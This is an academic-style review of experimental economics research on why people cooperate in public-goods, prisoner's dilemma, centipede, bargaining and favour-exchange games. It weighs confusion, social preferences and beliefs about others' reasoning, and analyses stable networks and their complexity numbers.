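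Anyone who understands the payoffs can calculate her earnings from the contributions, so being shown her earnings should make no difference. A conditional cooperator who gives less because others disappointed her needs to know only what they gave. But contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster among people who saw only their earnings than among people who saw only contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin took this as evidence that confused people were learning what giving cost them, and they found that information about others had little or no effect on the decline. This is better evidence about the decline than a comparison with play against computers, because everyone was playing the ordinary game with real people. However, seeing a low payment might discourage even people who knew they would receive one.

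### Whether people who understand the game still cooperate

In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) questioned both parts of the confusion account. They compared the ordinary repeated game with a version that gave players only limited information about the game. They concluded that errors do not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are, and that simple learning cannot produce the decline in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

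"Black box" experiments restrict information further. Participants put virtual coins into a box and see what comes back, without knowing that they are in a public-goods game. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* compares boxes that secretly connect people to one another with boxes that connect them to computers. The rate at which contributions declined did not differ significantly between the two.

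How much people learned depended on the payoffs. In groups of three where each coin returned 0.4 to its owner, people put in 3.0 of their 20 coins in the last of 16 rounds if the box hid humans, and 4.7 if it hid computers. When each coin returned 0.8, they still put in about 10. Contributing a coin costs its owner 0.6 in the first case and only 0.2 in the second, and the smaller loss is harder to notice among the changes that other people's choices cause. This may be partly why researchers disagree about whether learning can explain the usual decline. It also means that a higher return can raise contributions among people who do not know they are benefiting anyone.

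A more direct approach is to tell people which choice earns them the most and see whether they stop giving. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) did this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. Their 93 participants in Munich played in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and every point given returned 0.5 points to each group member. About half the participants received standard instructions. The rest also read that giving nothing would maximise their own income whatever the other players did, that the group would earn most if everyone gave everything, and why both statements were true.

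| | Standard instructions (48 people) | Best strategies explained (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Conditional cooperators | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Average one-round contribution | 9.23 | 8.02 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 9.14 | 7.47 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Granulo and colleagues concluded that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual patterns of cooperation. The results are weak evidence for that conclusion because, by their own calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 points or more in the one-round contribution, which is 41% of what people gave with standard instructions. The explanation also did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about the game, so it may not have taught them much.

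The right-hand column is more persuasive on its own, because 30 of the 45 people who had read that giving nothing would earn them the most still gave more when others gave more. It's hard to believe that all 30 had misunderstood what they read.

Cotten and colleagues saw something similar in a small classroom trial. They told students that the game was about voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. Only 3 of 25 students then failed to identify the most profitable choice, but contributions still started at about 50% and fell only to about 40% over ten rounds. Cotten and colleagues suggest that confused copying normally makes the decline steeper. When conditional cooperators cut their contributions, people who are looking for hints copy them, which discourages the conditional cooperators further. On this view, clearer instructions can remove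 much of the decline and still leave a good deal of cooperation.

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested whether people who match others' contributions are copying them without thinking. The ordinary game can't show this, because a thoughtful person and a thoughtless one can both give 2 tokens when the others give 2 and 12 when the others give 12. They therefore had 148 people fill in tables for that game and for three others in which a selfish player should give something.

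In one of these games, a selfish player with 20 tokens does best by giving 7, whatever the others do. If the others give 2 each and she also gives 2 instead of 7, she earns 75 pence less and each of them earns £2 less. Neither selfishness nor kindness can justify matching the others here, but someone who copies others out of confusion would have no reason to avoid it.

Fallucchi and colleagues classified 27% of participants as strong conditional cooperators because they matched others' contributions almost exactly in the ordinary game. In the new game, the typical strategy in this group was to give 7 when the others gave less than that, and to match them when they gave more. In another game, the most profitable contribution fell from 9 to 4 as the others gave more. The typical strong conditional cooperator followed the falling amount at first and switched to matching only when matching began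 to help the group, so contributions fell and then rose, a pattern that blind copying can't produce.

This is the best evidence that some conditional cooperators understand the game, but it doesn't cover all of them. Another 22% matched others only partly in the ordinary game, and their behaviour in the new games varied widely. In two of these games, Fallucchi and colleagues could not reliably distinguish this group from people who were maximising their own earnings. Participants also made their choices on a screen that showed what each token would earn for its owner if she kept it and for everyone if she gave it, which may have prevented misunderstandings that would arise with ordinary instructions. If so, it had surprisingly little effect on behaviour in the ordinary game, where the proportions of free riders and strong conditional cooperators were similar to those in the earlier Fischbacher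 experiments.

### Testing comprehension

Most experimenters quiz participants beforehand to check that they understand the game. A 2024 dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* showed how much the quiz results depend on the questions asked. It began with *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reported two experiments that gave participants extra training to minimise confusion. Participants could not start until they had answered every quiz question correctly.

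After this training, the types in Wang and colleagues' experiments differed significantly between games with humans and games with computers, and people gave significantly more to humans. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other failed a further test of understanding. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, are the crucial factor when people play with humans, and suggested that people who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

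Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that Wang and colleagues had also used a comprehension question from Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, and that 74% of the participants in the second experiment got it wrong. The two questions look similar:

- Wang and colleagues told participants that the others had given 30 units in a one-shot game, and asked, "if you want to maximize your own benefit, how much should you contribute".
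- Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West asked about a player who wants to maximise her earnings in one round, "does the amount they should contribute depend on" what the others contribute.

The right answers are zero and no. A participant can answer the first question by doing the arithmetic for a single case, or by remembering the answer from a quiz she has just passed. To answer the second, she has to see that zero is best in every case. Strømland and colleagues add that the second question identifies people who believe their contribution can influence what others give in the same round. Such a person might know what to do once the others have given 30 units, but still think that in the real game she would earn more by giving first to set an example.

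The first question can therefore miss confused people. Cotten and colleagues noticed that people who think giving is profitable when everyone else gives will often answer "zero" when asked for the most profitable contribution. The second question may overstate confusion, because a player's earnings do depend on what the others give, and a hurried reader could answer yes for that reason. Neither 4% nor 74% is a good estimate of how many people misunderstood the game.

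*Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments* (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2017) had a much larger sample of 2,042 people. According to Strømland and colleagues, about 40% failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues', even though they too had passed a quiz. Those who failed also cooperated differently from the rest. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between people's answers to the second question and how they cooperated, but only 72 people took part in that experiment, too few to rule one out.

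Fosgaard and Wengström, two of the researchers behind the larger study, wrote their own letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024). They pointed out that Wang and colleagues had credited their training with reducing confusion without running a comparison group that received less training. They also found it odd to dismiss confusion when people were still giving substantial amounts to computers.

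Fosgaard and Wengström prefer a longer test, with six questions and payment for correct answers. It asks which choice is best for the player and which is best for the group. The second part matters because misunderstanding can reduce giving as well as increase it. A generous person who doesn't realise that her tokens help the group has no reason to give them. The larger study also found that how well people understood the incentives depended on whether the instructions described taking from a common account or giving to it, and that this was linked to how much they cooperated. A change of wording that seems to affect people's willingness to cooperate may partly be affecting how well they understand the game.

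Wang and colleagues replied to the letters from Strømland and colleagues and from Fosgaard and Wengström, arguing in both replies that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because people may cooperate out of concern for others after careful training while much of the cooperation in earlier experiments with less training may have come from confusion.

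### What makes people match others' contributions

A comparison between humans and computers changes several things at once. In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2020) kept all the players human and removed one possible reason for matching others' contributions at a time. Participants played in groups of four with 10 tokens each, and every token contributed returned 0.75 to each member. Before choosing, they could use an on-screen simulator to see how changes in contributions would affect everyone's earnings. Each participant then filled in four tables.

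| What the average in the table refers to | Reasons that could make someone match it |
|---|---|
| What her three partners chose to give | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, other causes |
| What three people outside her group chose, which now counts as her partners' contributions | Conformity, inequality aversion, other causes |
| Random contributions that a computer made for her partners | Inequality aversion, other causes |
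| Three random numbers with no connection to her partners' contributions | Other causes |

Reciprocity means answering kind intentions with kindness, so it gives no reason to match in the second row, where the partners did not choose the amounts. Conformity means doing as others do, so it gives no reason to match when a computer picks the amounts at random. Someone who dislikes inequality still has reason to match in the third row, because her partners keep whatever the computer doesn't contribute for them. In the last row, a computer again decides what the partners give, but the player sees only irrelevant numbers.

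People kept matching even these. Katuščák and Miklánek measured how steeply contributions rose in each table and attributed about two thirds of the average slope to the causes that remained in the last row. They attributed about a quarter to inequality aversion, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity.

These shares describe how contributions respond to the numbers in the table, not how much people give. Someone who gives 5 tokens in every row has no slope, however generous she is. The shares also rest on the assumption that each person treated the four tables as separate problems. If people got used to matching in one table and kept doing it in another, some of the apparent response to irrelevant numbers could be a habit that started with a social motive.

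Katuščák and Miklánek think the most important remaining causes are confusion and anchoring, which means letting an irrelevant number influence a decision. They also raise the possibility of experimenter demand, in which participants do what they think the experimenter expects. A participant who has to fill in a table with a row for every possible average may feel that her answers ought to vary and that writing zero every time would miss the point.

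The table can affect her in two ways. She might conclude that the others' average must affect which contribution earns her the most, since the experimenter keeps asking about it. That is a mistake about the payoffs, and a better explanation should correct it. Or she might know that zero earns the most but vary her answers because she wants to cooperate with the experimenter. In that case she isn't confused, so she would pass every comprehension test, and no explanation of the payoffs would change her behaviour. Her choices serve a real aim, but it has nothing to do with the other players' earnings.

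Computer opponents do not remove the motive to please the experimenter, because the experimenter is still there. This motive could explain why some of Wang and colleagues' well-trained participants gave to computers, which Houser and Kurzban's method would count as confusion, and why Granulo and colleagues' participants kept matching after reading that doing so would cost them money. The careful strategies that Fallucchi and colleagues found do not exclude it either, since someone who matches to please the experimenter can still avoid choices that would leave everyone worse off.

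## The case that beliefs about others' reasoning drive cooperation

A selfish player who understands a game perfectly may still cooperate because she doubts that the other players understand it as well as she does. To study such doubts, many economists use level-k models, which describe how far a person reasons and how far she expects others to reason. The best-known application of these models is to a guessing game that doesn't involve cooperation.

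### Steps of reasoning

In the guessing game, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so two thirds of it can't be above 66.7, and nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. But if nobody does, two thirds of the average can't be above 44.4. The argument continues down to 0, which everyone would choose if they all followed it to the end and expected the others to do the same. Real players choose much higher numbers. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012), 91 students played in groups of eight, and their average choice was 35.1.

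A level-k model explains this by assuming that people take only a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player picks a number at random, so level-0 choices average 50. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, and so on, and each chooses the best number given that belief.

In a cognitive hierarchy model, a player instead expects the others to be a mixture of all the levels below her own. The usual version assumes levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If τ is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players, so a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 40 and chooses 26.7.

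| Level | Choice in the level-k model | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy model, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random, 50 on average | Random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

These figures leave out the effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of eight, including it lowers the level-1 choice to 31.8.

A player who chooses 33 may be unable to take a second step of reasoning, or she may be able to take ten but expect everyone else to choose at random, in which case 33 is a good choice. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) distinguishes a player's cognitive bound, the number of steps she can take, from her behavioural level, the number her choice reflects. The level cannot exceed the bound, but a player who understands five steps will play at level 3 if she thinks her opponent is at level 2. Her choice reflects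 a belief about others' limits only when her level is below her bound.

### When such beliefs can change a choice

In a one-shot linear public-goods game, selfish players at level 1 and above all give nothing, because giving nothing is the dominant strategy. Gill and Rosokha (2026) note in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* that everyone from level 1 up likewise defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

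Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that repetition changes this. In their model, both players get 1 from each round of mutual cooperation and 0 from each round of mutual defection. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose also that one player thinks there is a 10% chance that her partner is not a selfish maximiser and can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move.

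She considers cooperating until her partner defects, and defecting from then on. If n rounds are left and she has cooperated so far, this plan earns n against a tit-for-tat partner and at worst −1 against a selfish one. Her expected earnings are therefore at least

0.1 × n + 0.9 × (−1)

With 30 rounds left, this comes to 2.1. If she defects for good instead, she earns at most 1.5, because neither kind of partner will cooperate with her after her first defection. So she does better by cooperating as long as more than 24 rounds are left, even though she is 90% sure that her partner is selfish.

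A selfish partner then has a reason to hide his selfishness. If he defects while she is cooperating, she learns that he isn't playing tit-for-tat. Both players then know they are facing a selfish maximiser, so the backward-induction argument applies and they defect until the end. He earns more by imitating tit-for-tat until late in the game. With these numbers, Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain, however long the game is, provided the players don't settle on an equilibrium they could both improve on.

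The formula is very conservative. Even if the partner were certain to play tit-for-tat, it would guarantee cooperation only while more than 10 rounds remained, although a selfish player facing such a partner would defect only in the last round. It therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation in a typical ten-round experiment, but it doesn't rule it out either.

The players' doubts can also be much more indirect. Suppose she knows that he is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. Kreps and colleagues show that he will imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she will pretend to be deceived because she earns more that way. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible when the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

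Doubting other people's reasoning helps cooperation here because players who reasoned thoroughly would stop cooperating. Doubt has the opposite effect in the favour-exchange game that Gallo and colleagues studied, where selfish players do favours only to avoid a chain of lost links. If a selfish player thinks her neighbours are too short-sighted to continue the chain, she expects to lose only the first link and sees little to lose by refusing. She does the favour only if she is confident enough that the others will see what follows from a refusal.

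### Opponents who reason better or worse

Agranov and colleagues tested whether people adjust to how well others reason by varying the opponents in the guessing game. The 91 students played one another. Another 99 students each played against seven economics graduate students, whom the instructions described as trained in such games, and another 85 each played against seven computers that picked numbers at random. The computers are level-0 players by design, so anyone who can take at least one step of reasoning should choose about 32 against them, even if she can take more.

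| Opponents | Average choice | Students at level 1 | Students at a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow students | 35.1 | 25% | 26% |
| Trained graduate students | 28.6 | 20% | 35% |
| Random computers | 34.3 | 49% | Not applicable |

About half of the students were at level 1 or above in every condition, and their opponents seem to have affected how many steps of reasoning they took. The other half did not reason strategically against anyone.

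To see whether individuals adjusted their choices to the group, Agranov and colleagues had another 54 students choose a number for each of eight groups, ranging from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average choice fell from 38.6 to 30.8 as graduate students replaced computers. About 43% of the students lowered their number or kept it the same each time a graduate student replaced a computer. Their average fell from 34.3 to 16.2, though the researchers had selected them because their choices never rose. Another 44% raised and lowered their numbers with no clear pattern.

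This is good evidence that many people respond to their opponents, but it doesn't show that only their beliefs changed. Telling a student that her opponents have training in the game may also prompt her to think harder about it.

Another experiment, in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive the number they ask for. A player who asks for one token fewer than her opponent gets 20 extra, and if both ask for the same number, each gets 10 extra. A player who ignores her opponent will ask for 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so Alaoui and Penta could infer a player's level of reasoning almost directly from her number.

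The 120 participants were students in Barcelona. In half of the sessions, they knew whether their opponent studied humanities or mathematics and sciences. In the other half, they knew whether their opponent had scored high or low on a test of logical and strategic puzzles. Students in every group chose lower numbers against mathematics and science students, or against high scorers, than against humanities students or low scorers. They also chose lower numbers when Alaoui and Penta raised the bonus for undercutting from 20 tokens to 80, which suggests that people think further ahead when doing so earns them more.

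Some students also considered what their opponents thought of them. Mathematics and science students and high scorers chose lower numbers when their opponent from the weaker group knew whom he was facing than when they played against a number he had chosen for a game within his own group. They apparently expected him to try harder against them.

Alaoui and Penta then taught 80 of the students how perfectly rational players would reason their way down to 11, and had them play again against people who had not had the lesson. Against opponents from their own group, students in the stronger group lowered their numbers by 0.71 on average and those in the weaker group by 0.85. The weaker group lowered theirs by 1.92 against the stronger group. Only the change among stronger students facing weaker opponents was not significant. A student who already understood the reasoning, but expected less of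 her opponent, would have had no reason to change her number.

Many students had therefore been at the limit of their own understanding, especially when they thought their opponents were at least as good as they were. Practice may explain part of the change, because the lesson came after the first set of games. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber in which people chose lower numbers as they repeated a guessing game, even though they learned nothing about the results. But practice should also have lowered the numbers that stronger students chose against weaker opponents.

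Beliefs about opponents still affected students' choices after the lesson. Students in the stronger group chose numbers 1.06 higher against the weaker group than against their own, and those in the weaker group chose numbers 1.14 lower against the stronger group than against their own. Alaoui and Penta conclude that neither ability nor beliefs alone can explain how people play.

They also argue that altruism is not a problem in this game, since even an altruist has to work out what her opponent will choose. That makes the game good for studying beliefs about others' reasoning, but the clearest evidence of such beliefs therefore comes from a game in which nobody decides whether to cooperate.

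Gill and Rosokha applied the level-k model to a game where people do have to decide this. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 75% chance of continuing after every round, so students could not reason backwards from a known last round. At the start of each dilemma, a student chose one of ten complete plans, such as always defecting or playing tit-for-tat. A level-0 player picks a plan at random, and a level-1 player picks the best plan against an equal mixture of all ten. In the first and last dilemmas, students also estimated how many of the others would choose each plan.

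The number of students who expected something close to an equal mixture fell from 187 in the first dilemma to 113 in the last. The share whom Gill and Rosokha classified as only level 1 fell from 15% to 8%, while the share at level 2 rose from 20% to 33%. This suggests that people expect more reasoning from others as they gain experience. But the method allows for fairly large errors in both choices and beliefs, and about a third of the students still fitted neither level.

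The experiment also shows that a choice may be weak evidence of the belief behind it. When mutual cooperation paid only slightly more than mutual defection, always defecting was the best plan both for someone who expected an equal mixture and for someone who was certain that everyone else would always defect.

### Bargaining with robots

In bargaining, people may make generous offers because they care about fairness, because they can't reason backwards, or because they doubt that the other side can. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues studied a three-round bargaining game in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002). The rules appear in their earlier paper, *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993). Two players have $5.00 to divide, and the first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes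 an offer. If the first player refuses that, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and she makes a final offer.

In the last round, a selfish first player can keep practically the whole $1.25. So the second player has to offer her $1.25 in round two, and he keeps the other $1.25. Knowing this, the first player offers him $1.25 at the start and keeps $3.75.

Participants offered other people $2.11 on average, 86 cents more than the equilibrium. They offered $1.84 to robots, which they knew would play the equilibrium strategy, and $1.22 to robots after instruction in backward induction. Replacing people with robots therefore removed 27 cents of the excess, and instruction removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues also recorded which sums participants looked at. Without instruction, participants did not look at the later rounds in the order that backward induction requires, or for long enough. The team concluded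 that most of the excess came from limited computation and some from fairness.

The 27 cents may overstate the role of fairness, because playing against a perfect robot removes doubts about the other side's reasoning as well as concern for its earnings. Another part of the experiment suggests these doubts could matter. When trained participants, who had quickly learned backward induction, bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. A trained player who expects an untrained one to refuse $1.25 has a purely selfish reason to offer more. But she might also offer more because she thinks it fair, and the untrained player might refuse a low offer out of resentment rather than poor reasoning.

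### Chess players and the centipede game

The centipede game is a repeated dilemma in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two piles of money or pass. Taking ends the game and leaves the smaller pile for the other player, while passing makes both piles grow. Suppose the piles start at $4 and $1 and double after every pass. If the game has four turns and nobody takes, the first player gets $64 and the second gets $16.

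At the last turn, the second player can take $32 or pass and get $16, so a selfish player takes. The first player should therefore take $16 at the third turn rather than pass and end up with $8. The same reasoning leads the second player to take at the second turn and the first player to take $4 at the first turn. In experiments, people usually pass several times.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had chess players play this kind of game, assuming these players were used to thinking ahead. Most of the highly ranked players took the money at the first turn. In a further experiment, games came closer to the equilibrium when students faced chess players. One would expect this if students usually pass because they think their opponents won't reason backwards.

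Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) found the opposite behaviour among chess players, who almost never took the money at the first turn of the centipede game. Yet many of them played well in a different game that requires backward induction but leaves no room for cooperation, and a player's performance in that game was not systematically related to how he or she played the centipede game.

The two results conflict about what chess players do, but neither shows that people who pass are bad at backward induction. In the example above, a first player who has reached the third turn can take $16 or pass. If she thinks the second player will pass at the last turn with probability p, she should pass when

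64p + 8(1 − p) > 16

which means p only has to be above one in seven. Someone who can do backward induction perfectly well will still pass if she has this much doubt about her opponent. Chess players in one experiment may simply have trusted their opponents more, or expected worse reasoning from them, than chess players in the other.

### Expecting kindness instead

The calculation also works if she thinks one opponent in seven is an altruist. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) explained their centipede experiment this way. *Preferences-dependent Learning in the Centipede Game* (Gamba and Regner, 2019) describes their explanation as one in which a few altruists always pass and selfish players imitate them to earn more. In the example, if more than one in seven players are altruists and everyone knows it, every selfish player passes until the last turn, even if they all reason perfectly and know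 that the others do too.

This explanation therefore does not require players to doubt anyone's reasoning. However, the centipede data do not clearly support it. Gamba and Regner note that most later experiments have given less support to models based on altruism than to models in which people make errors or reason through a limited number of steps.

Their own experiment suggests that selfish people may stop early because they trust others too little. They measured how much participants cared about others' earnings, then had them play 40 rounds a week later. When participants chose their stopping points in advance and saw only the results of their own games, selfish people kept stopping earlier than others, because someone who stops early never finds out whether the opponent would have passed. The difference disappeared when participants also saw statistics on how everyone in the opponent's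 role had played. When players instead moved one after another, there was no significant difference to begin with. The statistics showed how often others passed but didn't show whether they did so out of kindness or poor reasoning.

The reputation model has the same ambiguity. Kreps and colleagues describe the unusual partner as someone who can only play tit-for-tat, but add that they could prove the same results for a partner who can play any strategy and prefers tit-for-tat. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested this model directly in an experiment.

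A belief in kindness does not always have such a strong effect. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues assume that each player sees a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. Long cooperation is then possible, but so is constant defection, because someone who enjoys mutual cooperation will still defect if she expects her partner to do so. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, starts by cooperating whatever she expects.

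Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, reaches a similar result for a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once. Each player values her own payoff plus α times the other player's, and knows her own α but not her partner's. If she believes that her partner will cooperate with probability q, she cooperates when her α is at least

[(P − S) + qK] / [(T − P) − qK], where K = (T − R) − (P − S)

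K is the gain from defecting against a cooperator minus the gain from defecting against a defector. In one of Hashidate's examples, T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −2, so K is −1 and the threshold is (2 − q)/(2 + q). The α a player needs to cooperate therefore falls from 1 if they expect defection to 1/3 if they expect cooperation. If people's α values are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone expects defection and defects, and another in which everyone expects cooperation and cooperates.

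Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on people's altruism than on their beliefs about each other's altruism. This overstates the role of beliefs, which matter only for people who already care about others to some degree. A selfish player has an α of zero and the threshold is always above zero, so no belief will make her cooperate. The equilibrium in which everyone defects is fragile in this example. If people expect even 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% will do so, and if they then raise their expectations to match, cooperation will keep spreading.

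The effect of beliefs also depends on the payoffs. When K is positive, a player has more to gain by defecting if she expects the other to cooperate, so she needs to be more altruistic to cooperate herself. When K is zero, as in a two-person linear public-goods game in which each player gives everything or nothing, her expectations don't change how altruistic she needs to be.

Hashidate's model also predicts that, of two equally altruistic people with the same expectations of others' altruism, the one more confident in those expectations should cooperate more often. A player who distrusts her estimate of how altruistic others are will lean towards pessimism and may defect, even if the estimate favours cooperation. Hashidate suggests testing this by measuring altruism, expectations and confidence separately, but the paper is purely theoretical.

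## A favour-exchange game in which cooperation depends on foresight

People often do favours for someone whose help they may not need again for a long time. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, asked why people do such favours when no single relationship is valuable enough to justify them. In their model, people help because they can lose other relationships too if they refuse one person. Gallo and colleagues simplified this model and turned it into a laboratory game.

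### What a favour costs and what a link is worth

In the model, a player sometimes needs a favour from one of her neighbours in the network. The neighbour can do the favour, which costs him c and gives her a larger benefit v. Or he can refuse, which costs him nothing at the time but permanently deletes the link between them. Let p be the chance in each period that she asks him for a favour, and also the chance that he asks her. Future payoffs count for less, by a factor of δ per period. A link that lasts forever is then worth

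b = p(v − c)/(1 − δ)

to each of the two. If c is 15, v is 25, p is 0.01 and δ is 0.99, for example, b is 10.

Gallo and colleagues study the case in which 2b > c > b, so a favour costs more than one link is worth but less than two. A selfish player with only one link always refuses, because with the numbers above she would be paying 15 to keep a link worth 10.

A line of players loses all its links for this reason, starting from the ends. The players at the two ends have one link each, so they refuse when asked for a favour. Their neighbours then become the new ends and refuse in turn.

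A player who refuses a favour in a ring loses one of her two links, which turns the ring into a line with her at one end. She will then refuse the next favour her remaining neighbour asks. He can foresee this, so he gains nothing by helping her and will refuse her too. She saves 15 by refusing but loses two links worth 20, so she would have been better off doing the favour.

This holds only if a favour costs less than 2b, the value of two links. If it cost more, players in a ring would refuse too, and only networks in which everyone had at least three links could survive. The model also assumes that b is the same for every link. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) drops that assumption and lets a player turn to several partners for the same help, so the value of a link depends on the rest of the network.

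### Stable networks and social quilts

A stable network is one in which no selfish, fully rational player gains by deleting a link. The formal definition starts from the empty network, which is stable because it has no links to delete, and builds up. A larger network is stable if, whichever link a player deletes, the players can fall back on a smaller stable network that meets two conditions:

- The player who deleted the link has at least two fewer links than before.
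- No other stable network that is still available would leave every player with at least as many links and someone with more.

The second condition makes the threat of collapse credible. In a ring of four players with one extra link across the middle, either player on the extra link can refuse the other a favour and leave the outer ring intact. All the players would then be better off keeping the ring than abandoning everything, so the player who refuses can expect to lose only one link. She therefore refuses, and the network is unstable even though everyone has at least two links. A complete network of four players is also unstable, because a refusal eventually leaves a ring of four, and the player who refused has again lost only one link. Adding links can therefore destroy cooperation among selfish players.

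Many networks are stable, so Jackson and colleagues narrowed them down by requiring that when a player deletes a link by mistake, the only links lost as a result are among that player and her neighbours. The networks that meet this requirement are social quilts, which consist of triangles and contain no cycles of more than three links. Two triangles that share one player are an example. A mistake in one triangle destroys that triangle and leaves the other intact. A ring of five is stable but isn't a social quilt, because after a single mistake people on the far side of the ring also lose their links.

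### The complexity number

Gallo and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness. If links disappear because people fail to foresee the consequences of a refusal, cooperation should last longest where those consequences are easiest to work out. They give the empty network a complexity number of 0. The number for any other stable network is one more than that of the largest stable network strictly inside it.

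Removing any link from a triangle leaves a line of two links. Neither a line nor a single link is ever stable, so the largest stable network inside the triangle is the empty one. The triangle's number is therefore 0 + 1 = 1.

Removing a link from a ring of five leaves a line of four links. Every smaller network inside it is a shorter line or a set of separate lines, and none of these is stable. The ring of five also gets 0 + 1 = 1.

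Two triangles that share a player have six links. If a player deletes a link in one triangle, that triangle's other two links go as well. The shared player keeps both her links in the other triangle, so that triangle survives. It is the largest stable network inside the original, and its number is 1, so the pair's number is 1 + 1 = 2. The number for three triangles that share one player is 3.

A network with a complexity number of 1 is a low-complexity network. It contains no smaller stable network except the empty one, so a single deletion unravels all of it. Gallo and colleagues prove that, when 2b > c > b, these networks are exactly the rings, including the triangle. In a stable network, everyone who has any links has at least two, since a player with one would refuse. So n linked players have at least n links, but a network of n players without a ring has at most n − 1. Every non-empty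 stable network must therefore contain a ring, which is stable by itself. If the network has any other links, the ring is a smaller non-empty stable network inside it, so its complexity number is at least 2.

### Whether the number measures difficulty

The complexity number counts stable networks nested inside one another, which is not the same as counting the steps a player has to think through. Two triangles with no link between them together have a complexity number of 2, but a player in one can ignore the other, so her decision is no harder than if hers were the only triangle.

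A ring of fifty players has a complexity number of 1, lower than that of two triangles sharing a player. But someone who tries to follow the collapse link by link will find the ring much harder, because a refusal there leads to the loss of 49 more links, compared with two more in a triangle.

Players in a ring could reason by a shortcut. A player only needs to see that she would be left with one link, that she would then refuse her remaining neighbour, and that he would expect this and refuse her. This reasoning takes the same number of steps in every ring, so Gallo and colleagues' equal scores are right for players who use it.

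Another game suggests that players make more mistakes when the end is further away, even if a simple rule would let them win. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, had students take turns removing one, two or three items from an imaginary box of nine. Whoever took the last item lost. The player who moves second can always win by removing four minus the number the opponent has just removed. Across all rounds, students in a winning position made a mistake in 8% to 12% of their moves when six to eight items were left, but in fewer than 2% when two to four were left. If they had all known the rule, their error rate would not have depended on the number of items left.

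*High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) found similar short-sightedness among contestants in more than 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Many contestants appeared to maximise their chance of beating only the next contestant.

The model in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) fits this behaviour better. Each player can see a certain number of stages ahead from each move and is unsure how far opponents can see. A player who can see only two moves ahead might follow the collapse of a triangle to the end but not that of a ring of five. The complexity number can't reflect this difference, though it may still partly reflect how hard it is to see where a collapse will stop.

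### The triangle in points

In Gallo and colleagues' laboratory game, deleting a link represents refusing a favour. On her turn, a player can delete one of her links or keep them all. Each deletion immediately earns her 110 points, which represent what she saves by not doing the favour. Each link she still has at the end earns her 100 points. The round ends when all players in succession have kept their links, or when no links are left.

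If all three players in a triangle keep their links, each earns 200. If one player deletes a link and loses her other link in the collapse, she earns 110. A selfish player who expects the others to keep their links should therefore keep hers.

But suppose she thinks there is a chance q that the network will collapse anyway. If keeping her links earns 200 when the network survives and nothing when it collapses, deleting is better when

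110 > 200(1 − q)

which means q has to be above 0.45. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/(2b). At 150 points per deletion, the triangle would still be stable by the formal definition, but a 25% chance of collapse would be enough to make her delete. Stability therefore says what players should do if they are sure of one another, and nothing about how much doubt the network can withstand.

The threshold applies to the whole group, so cooperation in a larger group requires more trust in each member. Suppose a player moves first and thinks each of the others will independently delete a link with the same probability. She should delete a link once that probability reaches about 26% in a triangle but only about 14% in a ring of five, although both networks have a complexity number of 1.

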